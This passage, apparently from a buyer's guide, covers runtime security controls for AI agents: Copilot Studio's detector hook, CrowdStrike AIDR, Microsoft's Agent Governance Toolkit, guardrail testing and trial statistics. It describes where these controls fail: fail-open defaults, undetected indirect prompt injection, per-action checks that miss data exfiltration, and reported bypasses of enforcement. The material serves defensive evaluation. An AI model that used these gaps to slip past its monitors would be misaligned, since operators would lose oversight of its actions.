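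Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, has a hook for outside detectors. Before each tool call, the hook sends the detector the proposed call, the user's latest prompt, recent messages and the results of earlier tools. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a detector, AIDR, that can use this hook. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that AIDR analyses only the tool's name and inputs, not what the tool returns. The hook accepts only "allow" or "block", so if a customer writes a rule to redact card numbers, AIDR reports the match and allows the call unchanged.

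This combination could not enforce the bank-details rule, because the agent's payment tool has no account field. AIDR would receive little more than "create_draft, order 8120", which doesn't show that the account is two days old. Microsoft publishes the interface for developers, so the company could put its own detector behind the same hook. That detector could look up the account in the finance system, but it would have to answer within a second. A block also stops the agent and notifies the user, so the company would still have to build the queue in which clerks review held payments.

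Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that developers add to an agent's own program. When Microsoft released it in April 2026, it had seven packages, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes:

- a policy engine that checks actions before they run;
- cryptographic identities for agents that communicate with each other;
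- a runtime with privilege levels and an emergency stop;
- reliability tools, such as circuit breakers that halt a failing process;
- a compliance package that collects evidence for auditors;
- signing and verification for plugins;
- controls on the training of agents by reinforcement learning.

A team can start with the policy engine alone. Microsoft says the engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to each action when an agent runs in a single process. It expects a delay of 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on a network, mostly from cryptography and network traffic.

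Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, written before version 4 of the toolkit, describes the toolkit's gaps with unusual candor. The toolkit evaluates each action separately, so an agent with permission to read a customer list and post to Slack could post the list there. It doesn't detect an indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. Its log shows what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. An investigator might therefore find a draft logged as allowed even though the finance system had rejected it.

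The most dangerous gap is that the toolkit allows every action if a developer connects it but forgets to load any policies. The dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode denies any action that no rule permits. Microsoft also maps the toolkit to all ten of OWASP's agentic risks, but a buyer who read only that label would not learn about these limits.

### Independent tests are still scarce

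Buyers have little outside evidence. In March 2026, NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, wrote that nobody had independently validated AI guardrails through standardized testing. Two test programmes followed that spring. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) set out 32 scenarios, including eight that measure false alarms, with results planned for August. The test penalises products that block an attack without logging it, because the security team then has nothing to investigate.

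NSS Labs (2026) published its own test method in April. The method covers tool misuse, and NSS Labs doesn't give vendors full details of the test cases in advance. But it tests each product against the features its vendor documents, so a good result may not cover a check that a particular buyer needs. AMTSO's guidelines were still a draft in June. In December, *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposed replacing occasional tests with continuous independent assurance. Liles writes for Cisco, which sells products of this kind.

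A company should also work out what a classifier's published scores would mean for its own workload. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) tested several products on labelled examples and ranked DKnownAI Guard first. That product caught 96.5% of the attacks and correctly passed 90.4% of the harmless examples. At that rate, if a company received 400 honest invoices a day, it would wrongly flag about 38 of them, which may be more than one clerk can review. The number could be lower, because ordinary invoices may be easier to classify than the test examples. The company should also check whether anyone who worked on a comparison is employed by the winning product's vendor.

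### A trial the buyer can run

The accounts-payable company could test any of these products in six steps:

1. Watch without blocking. The company connects the product in a mode that only records, and leaves it running on real invoices for two weeks. AWS counts the requests whose outcome a logged policy would have changed. A count of zero means that enforcing the policy wouldn't have blocked this traffic, but a broken rule that never matches anything also produces zero.
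2. Replay the threat cases. The team submits the forbidden tool calls from its threat model, then sends complete malicious emails through the agent.
3. Replay honest work. The sample should include awkward cases, such as the cleaning company's new account, a disputed delivery and the rush at the end of the month.
4. Try every route to each tool. A tester uses the agent's credential from another program, calls the finance system directly, and tries to send data through a calendar invitation. AWS's promise, for example, covers only actions that pass through its gateway.
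5. Cut the connection. The team blocks the product's network access, delays its answers by two seconds, makes it return an error, and starts it with no policies loaded. Payment drafts should stop each time.
6. Measure the results. The team records missed attacks, false alarms, completed invoices, and both the typical delay and the slowest 1%.

Step 5 matters because a control's behaviour during a failure often depends on a setting. By default, Copilot Studio lets the agent continue if the detector fails. Microsoft offers an option to block instead, but another note in the same preview documentation says the tool runs if the detector doesn't answer within a second. CrowdStrike's guide says the chosen setting also applies to late answers. A buyer can find out which is correct in a few minutes by delaying an answer.

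Step 3 and the count of completed invoices would expose a product that passed the other steps by refusing every payment.

### How many cases the trial needs

If a control misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a control that misses 1%, and a trial of 300 cases:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A control that misses 1% of attacks has less than a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a 300-attack trial. A team that sees no misses in such a trial can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1% for attacks like those it tested.

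| Independent cases with no miss | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one miss, the company needs about 473 cases to make the same 1% claim. The claim also applies only to the mix of attacks in the trial. If the company divides 300 cases equally among its five threats, it has 60 for each and could still be missing almost 5% of the attacks on bank details.

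Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Three hundred rewordings of one email may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they are closer to one case than to 300. Repeating an identical call to a deterministic policy engine adds no information. The cases need to differ in ways that could change the result, such as the route, the tool, the timing and the kind of lie. Even then, an attacker who studies the control will look for something the trial left out.

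False alarms are easier to count because there is plenty of honest work to test on. The company receives 4,000 invoices in ten working days. If the product flags none of the honest ones, its false alarm rate on ordinary invoices is probably below 0.1%, though two quiet weeks won't be representative of the end of the month.

### The case for each choice

Platform controls suit a company whose agents all run in one place. They need the least installation, and the supplier maintains them. But if the company moves to another framework, it often has to rewrite the rules it wrote for the first one's hooks. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its Agent Control Specification, but the manifest in its June announcement was labeled version 0.3.1-beta. The Agent Control Standard is equally new, so a company can't yet rely on either to let it move its rules without extra work.

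An independent product makes more sense for a company with agents on several platforms, or one that doesn't want the agent's supplier to judge the agent. But it also gives another firm access to sensitive data. Copilot Studio sends an outside detector the results of earlier tool calls, which for the accounts-payable agent could include confidential purchase orders. Microsoft warns that the detector's provider may process and store this data outside the customer's region. Customers can set CrowdStrike's AIDR to log only metadata, but Copilot Studio still sends it the rest of the data.

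The supplier may also change owners. Agent Security Index lists 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. One of them, Lakera Guard, is now Check Point AI Guardrails. A buyer should check before signing whether it can export its rules and logs in a format that other software can read.

Open-source software reduces this dependence. The Agent Governance Toolkit's core runs offline and stores policies and logs in common formats, and its licence lets anyone modify it. A company can therefore keep its logs in-house and continue using an old version if Microsoft stops developing the toolkit. But only three of the 24 complete runtime platforms listed in Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* have an open-source edition.

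The company takes on the upkeep in exchange. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, found that the toolkit had 265 open issues, one dominant maintainer and no cited production deployments. Version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, so early users had to migrate. Rubinlake also cites a red-team analysis that found 15 ways around the toolkit's enforcement. Microsoft (2026) said at launch that it hoped to move the project to a foundation so that no single vendor would control it, but it hadn't done so when Rubinlake wrote its assessment.

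Rubinlake expects most teams to have difficulty deciding who owns the policy files. A change means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so an accounts-payable manager would need a developer to alter a payment limit. Commercial products may offer an easier-to-use screen for this, but it creates a different problem if one person can loosen a limit without running the tests.

The accounts-payable company has one agent and one especially dangerous action, so it has little reason to buy a large monitoring platform. It could use its platform's identity service and logs, and write the bank-details rule as a small program inside the finance system, where the rule also covers the release of money. A classifier for incoming email would be worth paying for only if the trial showed that it caught attacks the rules missed, without more false alarms than the clerks could handle. The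 company should keep its rules, labels and test cases in its own files, because it will need to rerun the trial after each major update and before changing suppliers.
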